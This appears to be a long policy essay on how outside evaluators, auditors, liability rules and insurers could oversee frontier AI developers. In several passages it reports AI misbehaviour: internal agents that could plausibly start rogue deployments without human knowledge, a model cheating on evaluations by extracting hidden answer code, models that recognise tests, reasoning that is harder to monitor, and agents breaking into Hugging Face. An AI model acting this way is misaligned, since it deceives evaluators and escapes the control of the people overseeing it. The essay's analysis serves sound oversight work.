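Once a model is on sale, users can test some of the claims in its system card, but not what the developer writes about models that only its own employees use.

METR depends on developers for access more than for money. It says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for this work, although companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic provide access and tokens, the units used to meter model use. It lists 15 evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR could examine without permission. It needs the company's permission to examine an unreleased model.

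AIUC-1 comes closest to the inspections that card networks and ship insurers require. Schellman, one of its auditors, says AIUC helps the applicant fix any gaps and then tests the agent, after which a separate auditor decides whether it conforms. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, says that the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of hostile prompts. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, so it may notice if an agent gets worse between the yearly audits.

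The certified company receives a certificate, an audit report and a badge for its website or sales material, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. AIUC told Insurance Journal (2025) that the price and availability of AIUC's liability cover also depend directly on the audit. But AIUC wrote the standard, coaches applicants and runs the tests, and strict tests could drive applicants away. AIUC has more reason to be strict if it pays when a certified agent fails, or if the insurer that pays can drop AIUC.

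The certificate gives little information about how a frontier developer trains its models. A bank can use it to judge whether a customer service agent leaks account details, but not whether the underlying model's developer has its own unreleased agents under control. For that, the Cloud Security Alliance has audit guidelines for model providers, which call for an independent audit, at least once a year, of training environments, data pipelines and deployment systems. A customer with enough leverage could require such an audit in its contract with the developer.

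### Evaluators inside the company

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the most capable models they were using internally. METR could read the models' raw reasoning and received private information about how each company used and monitored them. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made those deployments highly resistant to countermeasures.

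The companies kept much control over this pilot. Any of them could have withdrawn without METR announcing it, and they could redact their non-public information. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which helped bring four rivals into one study but makes the study less useful to customers choosing between them.

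In September Amodei pledged that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company and publish key findings without its editorial control. OpenAI said it would do the same. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to a rival. Proposals included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

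Ten days later Anthropic announced terms that gave METR much more freedom. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Newer partners have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs approval to publish.

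Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants its evaluators to own no shares in it and not depend on it financially. METR appears to meet that standard. It is less clear whether Faculty, another evaluator, does, because it belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. A harsh report from Faculty could therefore damage a much larger business relationship.

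The field is also small enough for insurers and evaluators to share directors. Trout, Dattani and Kvist disclose in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, sits on METR's board. That connection will matter more if AIUC one day prices a developer's cover based on METR's findings.

By December OpenAI had announced what thezvi, in *AI #197*, called "at least some form of embedded evaluators".

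### What the redactions removed

METR produced its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) under an earlier agreement, separate from the embedded team. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's researchers analysed about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. The researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

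Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the danger. He acknowledged that this argument suits Anthropic commercially, but it may still be right. Tanker inspections do not raise this problem, because reporting a broken fire pump does not help anyone build a faster tanker.

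Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 has a public and a private version. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A customer whose contract let it leave once the factor reached two would have no reason to act if it saw only the public version, but good reason to ask for more evidence if it saw the private one.

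METR read the private version and partly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed. A counterparty that waited for it would have had the findings on the July models only in time for decisions about their successors.

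### How reliable the findings are

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR (2026) reported three results, depending on how it treated the cheating:

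| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same evaluator, model and set of tasks. METR considers none of them robust. If an insurer charged more for models with a horizon above 40 hours, the surcharge would apply to GPT-5.6 Sol under two of the methods but not under METR's standard one. METR still judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, but it relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI provided. OpenAI also had the right to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation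 as "robust formal oversight".

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Some models can recognise a test, so they may behave differently in it than in ordinary use. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor.

An evaluator may also find it hard to tell whether a clean result means that a model is safe. METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. A later model that misbehaves much less may be safer, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that a test before release cannot show which is true, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

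Checking a developer's written argument is easier than measuring its models. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing. Customers can take this as a sign that METR will contradict a developer it works with. But a reviewer who sees only the argument has to trust the facts in it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions.

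Nobody has yet shown that developers with better evaluations have fewer accidents. There are too few frontier developers for the kind of comparison Verizon made between breached and other companies. Suppose a safety practice halves a developer's rate of serious incidents from two a year to one. In any single year, the developer still has about a 40 per cent chance of having at least as many incidents as a rival without the practice. A developer that monitors its agents closely may also appear to have more incidents, because it finds more of them.

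### When outsiders learned of the 2026 incidents

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received a report of the incident on 10 September, 84 days later. An insurer that renewed the developer's policy on 1 July would have set its terms without knowing about the incident. These dates alone do not show whether the developer was slow to notice the incident or slow to report it. A reporting deadline can only fix slow reporting. Visa's three-day deadline for reporting a suspected breach, for example, does not help if the merchant suspects nothing.

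The attack on Hugging Face came to light much sooner because the victim noticed it. OpenAI's agents broke in between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, so for four days its customers could have read about the attack, but OpenAI could not have told them that it was involved.

METR did not publish a fuller account, its investigation of the agents' behaviour, until 26 August. OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a final report on the attack and removed non-public data, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, relaying Reuters. The researchers said their main conclusions had not changed. Tone and emphasis can still matter to a customer who reads only the opening pages before deciding whether to renew.

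Outsiders are most likely to hear about an incident when it harms another organisation that can detect it and has its own reasons to disclose it. If an agent disables monitoring on its developer's own network, only the developer may ever know. Public incidents are therefore an unrepresentative sample of all incidents, and probably leave out many of the warning signs an insurer would most want to see before an accident.

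### Laws on audits and auditors

Illinois will require annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028, and California has provided for a registry of auditors. Connecticut has set up a multiyear pilot in which it can approve up to five independent verification organisations, private bodies that certify that developers meet safety outcomes set by the state. Weil (2026) explains in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that a Connecticut certificate will help a company in court but will not fully shield it from liability. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers.

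Six technology companies also promised outside audits in the White House accord they signed in September. The accord is voluntary, and RBC-Ukraine notes that it gives no clear instructions for carrying out the audits. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, wide access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation.

Annual audits may be too infrequent for a frontier AI developer. METR thinks Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025, so an auditor who returned after 12 months might find models far more capable than those they last examined. Audits of a company's general practices would stay useful for longer than tests of one model. A law could also require a new audit after a large training run, as the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines do for material changes such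 as a new model architecture.

How much these laws help counterparties depends on who can read the audit results. If the auditor reports only to a public agency, the agency may act on a violation, but customers and insurers will be no better informed. They could use a registry to see which auditors exist. If the state removed careless auditors from the registry and said why, it would also help them judge the quality of an audit.

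### Who should choose the auditor

Weil objects to these schemes mainly because the developer would usually choose and pay its verifier, as a merchant does with its card-security assessor. He compares the verifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for the business of the companies whose securities they rated. Suppose five approved verifiers each have an even chance of failing a developer with a borderline safety record, and decide independently. If the developer can approach all five in turn, the chance that at least one will pass it is 97 per cent.

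A state could revoke the licence of any verifier that was too lenient, but Weil points out that it would then need enough expertise to second-guess the verifier's technical judgments, and that expertise would give it less reason to rely on private verifiers. He also objects to making a certificate a full shield from liability, because a developer would then have a reason to do only what earns the certificate, even if it knew of another cheap precaution.

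METR refuses payment, which removes one part of the conflict of interest. But the developer still decides whether to give METR access, and METR says its need for good working relationships affected how it ran the pilot at the four companies. Even if donors paid for every evaluation in the industry, that would not give evaluators a right of access.

Weil proposes legally requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that the insurer, which needs the audit, also pays if the audit is wrong. He cites Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, which began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who wanted honest assessments of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but he argues that this still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it could injure. Customers of frontier AI would put less pressure on the tester, because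 much of the harm would fall on other people.

An insurer could employ its own specialists or hire a firm such as an independent verifier. Suppose a thorough audit costs $2 million more than a superficial one and reveals a fault that, once repaired, removes a 1 per cent chance of a $500 million claim. The repair reduces the insurer's expected claims by $5 million, so the thorough audit is worth paying for. The insurer could also charge more to developers that are hard to examine, which would give them a financial reason to open their systems. Weil proposes requiring insurers to disclose their risk assessments and making them liable for false ones, so that other counterparties could use the results.

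The main reason to doubt that this would be enough is that cyber insurers also lost money on their mistakes, yet most still settled for questionnaires. Compulsory insurance would stop a developer from going without cover, but the developer could still choose the insurer with the lightest audit. If that insurer had underestimated the risk, it would eventually lose money, but when large claims are rare and hard to price, it could attract customers for years before facing one.

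Trade secrets would also make it harder for an insurer to compare developers, which is how it learns most. The developers are rivals and already worry about evaluators moving between them. If each one insisted on a separate team, as METR has accepted at Anthropic, an insurer might know a great deal about each developer, but its engineers could not warn one about a fault they had found at another.

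## Who bears the losses from frontier AI

An insurer will pay to inspect a frontier developer only if it stands to lose money when the developer has an accident. At present most of that loss would fall on others. Suppose a payroll company lets an AI agent move its clients' money, and a fault in the underlying model sends $50 million to criminals:

1. The clients claim the $50 million from the payroll company, because it chose to use the agent.
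2. The payroll company turns to the model's developer. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS reports that Anthropic and other developers offer comparable terms. If the payroll company paid $2.2 million, the average for Anthropic's large customers, it can recover no more than that.
3. The payroll company claims on its own insurance. A policy with a coverage exclusion for AI pays nothing. A specialist AI policy might pay, but such policies have limits of $25 million to $50 million at most.
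4. If the payroll company goes bankrupt before it has paid everyone, the clients keep the rest of the loss unless the government helps them.

The developer pays at most 4.4 per cent of the damage by this route. The clients never agreed to the cap, so they can also sue the developer directly for the full amount, but they would have to show that the developer was legally responsible for a fault that reached them through another company's software. If they won one case in ten, the developer could expect to pay $5 million, a tenth of the damage. The developer's insurer gains nothing by preventing losses the developer does not have to pay for, which is why Weil and Arnold doubt that insurance can work without liability.

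One argument for the cap is that the payroll company decided to let the agent move money without a human check, and the developer may not have known. CSIS adds that developers cannot yet price their own risks, so they can hardly take on their customers' risks too. But a customer cannot see how the developer trained the model or what faults its staff found. When one of those faults causes a loss, the cap leaves it with the customer, who had little chance of preventing it.

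Developers accept some of their customers' losses. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to cover business customers against certain intellectual property claims. These promises do not cover deaths, injuries, discrimination, fraud or cyberattacks. Developers could presumably offer similar promises about accidents if enough customers refused to buy without them.

### What a developer and its insurers could pay

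OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to a Financial Times report that CSIS cites. An executive at Aon, the broker that arranged it, said that insurers were not yet willing to put enough capital at risk to cover frontier developers. Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case, five times OpenAI's reported cover. The settlement is little evidence of how often AI will cause accidents, but it shows that claims against a developer can already exceed the insurance available.

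In the next table, a hypothetical developer has $300 million of insurance and $100 billion of its own to pay claims, and a court holds it liable for all the damage.

| Damage | Insurers pay | Developer pays | Left for victims or the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $1.5 billion | $300 million | $1.2 billion | Nothing |
| $20 billion | $300 million | $19.7 billion | Nothing |
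| $500 billion | $300 million | $100 billion | $399.7 billion |

The insurers' exposure e falls from 1 in the first row to 0.2, 0.015 and finally 0.0006. Like any insurer with a low limit, the insurers then have little reason to keep a large accident from getting worse. In the middle rows the developer bears most of the loss, which gives it a reason to take care but gives no counterparty a reason to supervise it.

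Trout, using figures from mid-2025, thought a sudden liability of $20 billion could bankrupt a start-up such as Anthropic. Anthropic could now pay such a claim with its current cash and the proceeds of its share sale, although it also has large commitments to its cloud suppliers. Frontier developers are now judgment-proof only against larger disasters. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States roughly $16 trillion, by an estimate Trout cites, while all American property and liability insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion.

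The state would pay for part of a disaster on that scale whatever the law said, through hospitals, emergency services and relief for victims. It might also rescue a developer it considered vital to the economy or national security. A developer that expects such help has less reason to avoid the disaster, an effect Trout calls charity hazard. His brief look at Deepwater Horizon suggests that such help was limited there, so a rescue is not certain.

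### Why a captive adds no outside inspector

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up a captive insurer, a subsidiary that insures its own parent company. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some of their risks. Suppose a developer pays its captive $50 million a year for $300 million of cover. The premium stays within the group, and a $300 million claim leaves the group $300 million poorer, just as it would without the captive. The captive's managers work for the developer, so they are unlikely to refuse it cover or demand that it delay a model.

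A captive can still bring in outsiders by buying reinsurance. If reinsurers take on $200 million of the $300 million, they have a reason to ask how the developer manages its agents, and they can decline the business if they dislike the answers. How much a captive helps enforcement therefore depends on how much risk it passes on, and a developer that wants to avoid questions can keep all the risk in its captive.

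### Insurers prepare to leave AI out

Most ordinary business insurance policies in the United States do not mention AI, and brokers generally expect them to pay for the kinds of failure seen so far. Insurers are now preparing to exclude AI explicitly. According to an April 2026 report by the news site The Information, cited by CSIS, state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI from coverage. More than 60 insurers filed for such clauses in 2026. One of them, W.R. Berkley, proposed wording that bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an unproven allegation could be enough to deny a claim.

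The approvals allow insurers to use these clauses, but they don't establish how many businesses have lost cover. AIG, for example, got permission but said it had no current plans to use its clause. Other insurers still cover AI losses, but only up to a small fraction of the policy's limit.

CSIS also presents a table showing whether eight types of insurance policy cover 14 AI risks, in which cover is readily available for only 13 of the 112 combinations. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, adapted the table from work the broker Aon published in 2023, so it cannot show a withdrawal of cover that began later. Some of the gaps are also expected because the policy is meant for a different kind of risk, as when an employment policy doesn't cover patent infringement.

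The new clauses mainly affect everyday accidents, because insurers had never knowingly covered the worst ones. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude losses from war-like acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure. A coverage exclusion is a poor way to improve safety. It removes moral hazard, since a business without cover pays for its own mistakes, but it treats careful and careless businesses alike and gives the insurer no reason to inspect them.

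Even so, the clauses could put indirect pressure on developers. CSIS argues that many businesses treat an activity they cannot insure as forbidden. If so, they would buy less AI or demand better terms. There is little sign of this yet. Anthropic's revenue was still growing quickly in the third quarter of 2026, months after the approvals, though many of its customers probably still had older policies. Some customers may also be mistaken about their cover. In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, the Geneva Association found that more than 60 per cent of medium-sized and large firms believed their policies already covered generative AI.

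A few specialist insurers do cover AI risks. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has experts examine an AI system and bases the premium partly on the system's error rate. Beazley, an insurer in the Lloyd's market in London, asks customers how they govern their use of AI before covering them. These insurers check whether a product works well for the business that uses it, and their coverage limits are far below the damage a frontier model might cause.

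### Nine tests of whether a risk is insurable

Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for insurable risks in 1982. The Geneva Association applied them to businesses' use of generative AI. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), which summarizes that work, identifies maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the main obstacles to insuring these risks.

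| Criterion | Concern about generative AI | Main obstacle? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of losses | Without systematic checks, it is hard to tell whether failures happen by chance | No |
| Maximum possible loss | One fault could disrupt services on a huge scale | Yes |
| Average loss | Misinformation and regulatory fines can be very costly | Yes |
| Loss frequency | Data are scarce, but insurers can expect enough in the medium term | No |
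| Information asymmetry | Insurers struggle to verify a customer's risks and how it manages them | Yes |
| Adequate premiums | Uncertainty may make cover too expensive for small businesses | No |
| Acceptable coverage limits | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits | No |
| Consistency with public policy | Lawmakers may object to cover for harmful or biased content | No |
| Legal permissibility | The law on copyright, liability and AI is still changing | No |

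CSIS lists loss frequency instead of average loss in its opening judgments, but its detailed discussion matches the original. The difference affects what insurers can do next, because claims will add to scarce data but won't reduce a very large maximum loss.

The Geneva Association calls its ratings "inherently subjective" and presents them as a basis for discussion. The rating for average loss looks the least secure. To show how widely losses vary, CSIS lists 812 Canadian dollars for a false answer by Air Canada's chatbot, $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to fraudsters who used deepfakes, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. But an insurer would price these separately, because they are a consumer dispute, a theft and a copyright case. Motor insurers likewise price cracked windscreens separately from fatal crashes.

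Information asymmetry matters most for private enforcement, because insurers struggle to enforce safety rules when they can't see their customers' risks clearly. It also affects who buys cover. Businesses that have already had a severe AI failure show more interest in insurance than others, so an insurer that charges everyone the same price will attract many of the riskiest customers.

### One fault and 1,000 policyholders

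AI cover can be expensive even when accidents are rare, because losses are correlated. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses for $10 million each, and each business has a 1 per cent chance of losing the full amount in a given year. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year.

If the losses are independent, about ten businesses will claim in a typical year. Fewer than one year in a thousand will bring more than 21 claims, so $210 million will almost always cover them. But if all 1,000 businesses use the same model, a single fault could hit every one of them. If the chance of such a fault is 1 per cent a year, the expected cost is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

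To be able to pay in the bad year, the insurer needs investors to put up whatever the premiums do not cover. If they want 5 per cent a year for risking that money, and the insurer has no other costs, the total premium P satisfies

P = expected claims + 0.05 × (largest likely loss − P)

| | Independent losses | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims a year | $100 million | $100 million |
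| Largest likely loss | $210 million | $10 billion |
| Premium for each business | About $105,000 | About $571,000 |

The premium is more than five times as high in the second case, though no business is any more likely to have a loss. Most of the extra premium pays for capital. A high premium therefore does not prove that insurers expect an accident, and a business cannot lower it much by being careful itself.

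An insurer in the second case has good reason to worry about the model's developer but has no contract with it. After paying its customers, the insurer could normally recover from the developer only what those customers could have recovered themselves. If each customer had paid $2.2 million in fees, the caps would limit the total recovery to $2.2 billion and leave the insurer with the other $7.8 billion. The insurer could instead require its customers to use only models that had passed an outside audit. A thousand customers with the same requirement would have far more leverage over the developer than any one of them alone. So far, insurers have mostly protected themselves with low limits and coverage exclusions, which are cheaper and require no one to understand the model.

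### Would the price change a developer's mind?

Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that if the law required frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, a few insurers might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover. He thinks they would charge about 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit a year, and he doesn't expect them to offer much more than $500 million. Ordinary cyber insurance costs 0.05 to 0.5 per cent of the limit, so AI insurance would cost at least 12 times as much per dollar of cover. The AI figures are informed guesses, because no such market exists.

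At those rates, a $500 million policy would cost $30 million to $50 million a year. A developer with revenue of $65 billion a year, slightly less than Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026, would spend under 0.1 per cent of it on the premium. If the insurer halved the premium for good safety practices, the developer would save at most $25 million a year. In the earlier example, the safety work alone cost $100 million, and a three-month delay to a new model brought the total to $2.3 billion.

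A larger policy would not solve this. If the premium were 10 per cent of the limit, a developer would have to buy $23 billion of cover for the whole premium to reach $2.3 billion. Trout estimates that no company holds more than $20 billion of insurance across all its policies. Premiums can influence smaller decisions, such as whether to pay for another round of tests, but they are too small to make a developer hold back a valuable model.

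Conditions of cover could do more if developers needed the cover, but at present they can manage without it. OpenAI and Anthropic already operate with insurance that would pay only a fraction of a large claim. Business customers commonly expect a developer to have general liability and cyber policies, but a customer that only asks for proof of insurance might accept a policy that excludes AI losses, just as some ports have accepted worthless certificates.

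If a law required catastrophe cover, a developer without it would have to stop, so s in the operator's inequality would be close to 1. With p at 0.5 and V at $54 billion, as before, the developer would accept the $2.3 billion cost of a delay if it saw even a 9 per cent chance (q) that the insurer would otherwise refuse cover. The insurer could easily afford to refuse, since it would lose at most $50 million in premiums. But a government might not let an insurer shut down a frontier developer that its agencies and thousands of businesses depended on. If the developer expected officials to step in, q could be low even though the insurer intended to refuse.

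### The dispute over crude prices

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat the failures of cyber insurers. A company that suffers a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI to find the weakness, so claims data will be incomplete. Most insurers employ no one who can audit a model, and customers will press them to keep their questions undemanding. There is little agreement on which safeguards work, beyond broad ideas such as testing and audits. Schwarcz and Wolff predict that insurers will base premiums on measures such as revenue and will help customers limit their liability, perhaps by hiring lawyers early or requiring symbolic safeguards, without making AI much safer. They make an exception for risks such as crashes of self-driving cars, which are visible and frequent enough to measure.

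Trout replies that an insurer can put an AI system through hostile tests quite cheaply, which nobody can do with a working nuclear reactor. He adds that insurers have priced rare disasters with very little data. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers were estimating one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved to be roughly the right scale. A government report of the time estimated one in every 20,000 years.

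Even if insurers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, Trout argues, premiums based on size would still restrain the industry, because a developer that deployed more AI would pay more. This is correct in principle, but the effect would be tiny at the prices he reports. A developer that doubled its revenue from $65 billion to $130 billion, and had to double its insurance cover too, would pay at most another $50 million, which is too little to make any company give up $65 billion of sales.

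His other argument is stronger. An insurer can refuse to sell a policy without a particular safeguard, and so raise the minimum standard, even if it cannot measure how much that safeguard reduces risk. For example, it could require that staff be able to shut down any internal agent within minutes and that they practise doing so, and an inspector could watch a drill. Another requirement might be more useful, but the insurer could impose this one without pricing the risk exactly. Schwarcz and Wolff's objection then applies mainly to the choice of safeguard, and to whether competition would let an insurer insist on it.

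Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff more than their papers' titles suggest. He does not expect an unaided market to deal with catastrophic risks, and like them he favours reporting laws. They disagree about whether lawmakers should also design an insurance market for catastrophes. Trout's employer, AIUC, could gain from a larger market for AI insurance, but he says he finished the research before joining and that the company did not fund it.

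An early test would be whether insurers ask developers for more than a questionnaire, and whether any developer changes a practice to get cover. If insurers with money at risk still accept a developer's own account of its safeguards, Schwarcz and Wolff are right about the current market.

### Ways to make others share the loss

Several designs would give developers' rivals, insurers or investors a larger share of the loss. They differ in how much else they supply.

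| Design | What it supplies | What it leaves missing |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory catastrophe cover from a mutual | Shared loss exposure among developers, and leverage from the legal requirement | Observable compliance, if members keep secrets from each other |
| Pools modelled on P&I clubs | Shared loss exposure among insurers, and credible exclusion of a single careless business | Leverage over the developers |
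| Three layers with federal reinsurance | Shared loss exposure up to the federal layer | Private exposure to the largest losses, and credible exclusion |
| Catastrophe bonds | Loss exposure for outside investors | Observable compliance and credible exclusion |

Trout proposes requiring only the few developers at the frontier to carry insurance. Each would need perhaps $2 billion or more of cover for specified catastrophes that insurers could not exclude, including biological attacks and critical infrastructure failures. Developers could not use captives, which are insurers they own themselves, because he argues that the largest companies would then insure themselves and smaller rivals would be left without affordable cover. The government would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they did not, it could make insurance companies provide the cover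 through a joint pool, probably at a higher price.

If five developers formed the mutual and each paid an annual premium of 10 per cent of a $2 billion limit, it would collect $1 billion a year. It would need two years without claims to save enough for one full loss, and until then it would depend on reinsurance or extra payments from its members. If the members shared a $2 billion loss equally, each of the four that did not cause it would pay $400 million. That sum would be enough to justify a joint team of inspectors, but it is only about 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for a developer the size of Anthropic. Each member would also have a fifth of the votes, so two or three that disliked a strict rule could probably block it.

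P&I clubs work differently because they can spread losses across thousands of ships. There are too few frontier developers to support several competing clubs, so clubs would better suit the businesses that use AI. A club could refuse to insure a hospital that let a model prescribe drugs without a doctor's approval, and other clubs could learn why. But if a model used by members of every club were faulty, all the clubs would face claims at once and would gain little by sharing them.

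CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop modelled on the nuclear scheme. In a hypothetical version, private insurers pay the first $500 million, five developers share the next $20 billion equally, and the government reinsures anything above that. A $10 billion accident at one developer would cost each of the five $1.9 billion, nearly five times as much as under the mutual. Each developer would want to know how the others trained their models, but would have no right to find out unless the law also gave a joint inspector access.

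The three-layer design has the same weakness as the cap on nuclear liability, because developers and insurers owe nothing more once damage passes $20.5 billion. The government could charge each developer a risk-based premium for the top layer, as Trout has suggested for disasters that no private insurer would cover. It would then need experts to assess that risk and would have to be willing to turn a developer down.

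A catastrophe bond raises money from investors in advance. They receive high interest, but if a defined disaster happens, they lose some or all of their capital, which the issuer uses to pay claims. Google's parent company has used such bonds for earthquake insurance. An earthquake bond can pay out according to the magnitude that seismologists publish. AI disasters have no similar measure, and investors might spend years in court over whether a model had caused one.

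Bonds would bring in capital that insurers cannot supply, and their prices would give outsiders a rough idea of how dangerous investors thought a developer was. But investors usually buy small parts of many bonds and have little reason to inspect each developer. They could refuse to buy the next issue, but that would hurt only a developer that needed the bond to operate. A higher interest rate would also be a weak incentive. An increase from 6 to 10 per cent on a $1 billion bond would cost the developer $40 million a year, about as much as the insurance premium that seemed too small to matter.

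### Whether rivals already share a reputation

Developers may share losses even without insurance or a contract. If the public blamed AI in general for an accident at one company, governments might restrict every developer, just as Japan closed undamaged reactors after Fukushima. Trout thinks frontier AI developers face this shared risk, but that each will be tempted to let the others pay to protect the industry's reputation.

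A developer can also benefit from a competitor's accident. Suppose it would gain 5 per cent in revenue from customers who left the competitor, but would lose a year's revenue if the government shut down the industry in response. The developer would lose money on average only if the chance of a shutdown were more than about 5 per cent. Nuclear companies had less to gain from each other's accidents, because most were regional monopolies whose customers could not switch.

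Events in 2026 suggest that developers share political risks more than commercial ones. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models, investors still paid more than the expected price for Anthropic's shares, and its sales kept growing. But regulators were looking into several developers at once, and six technology companies signed the same White House accord. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so they are weak evidence of how customers and investors would react to one.

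Fear for a common reputation would not prevent honest mistakes either. If five well-meaning developers each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, there is about a 23 per cent chance that at least one will release it. To avoid this, they would have to check each other's judgments before release. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could be a start, but considers it a very long way from being equivalent to INPO.

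Shared fear can also make an industry less open. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to come out. According to Trout, the two companies abruptly settled under pressure from other nuclear plant owners, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity.
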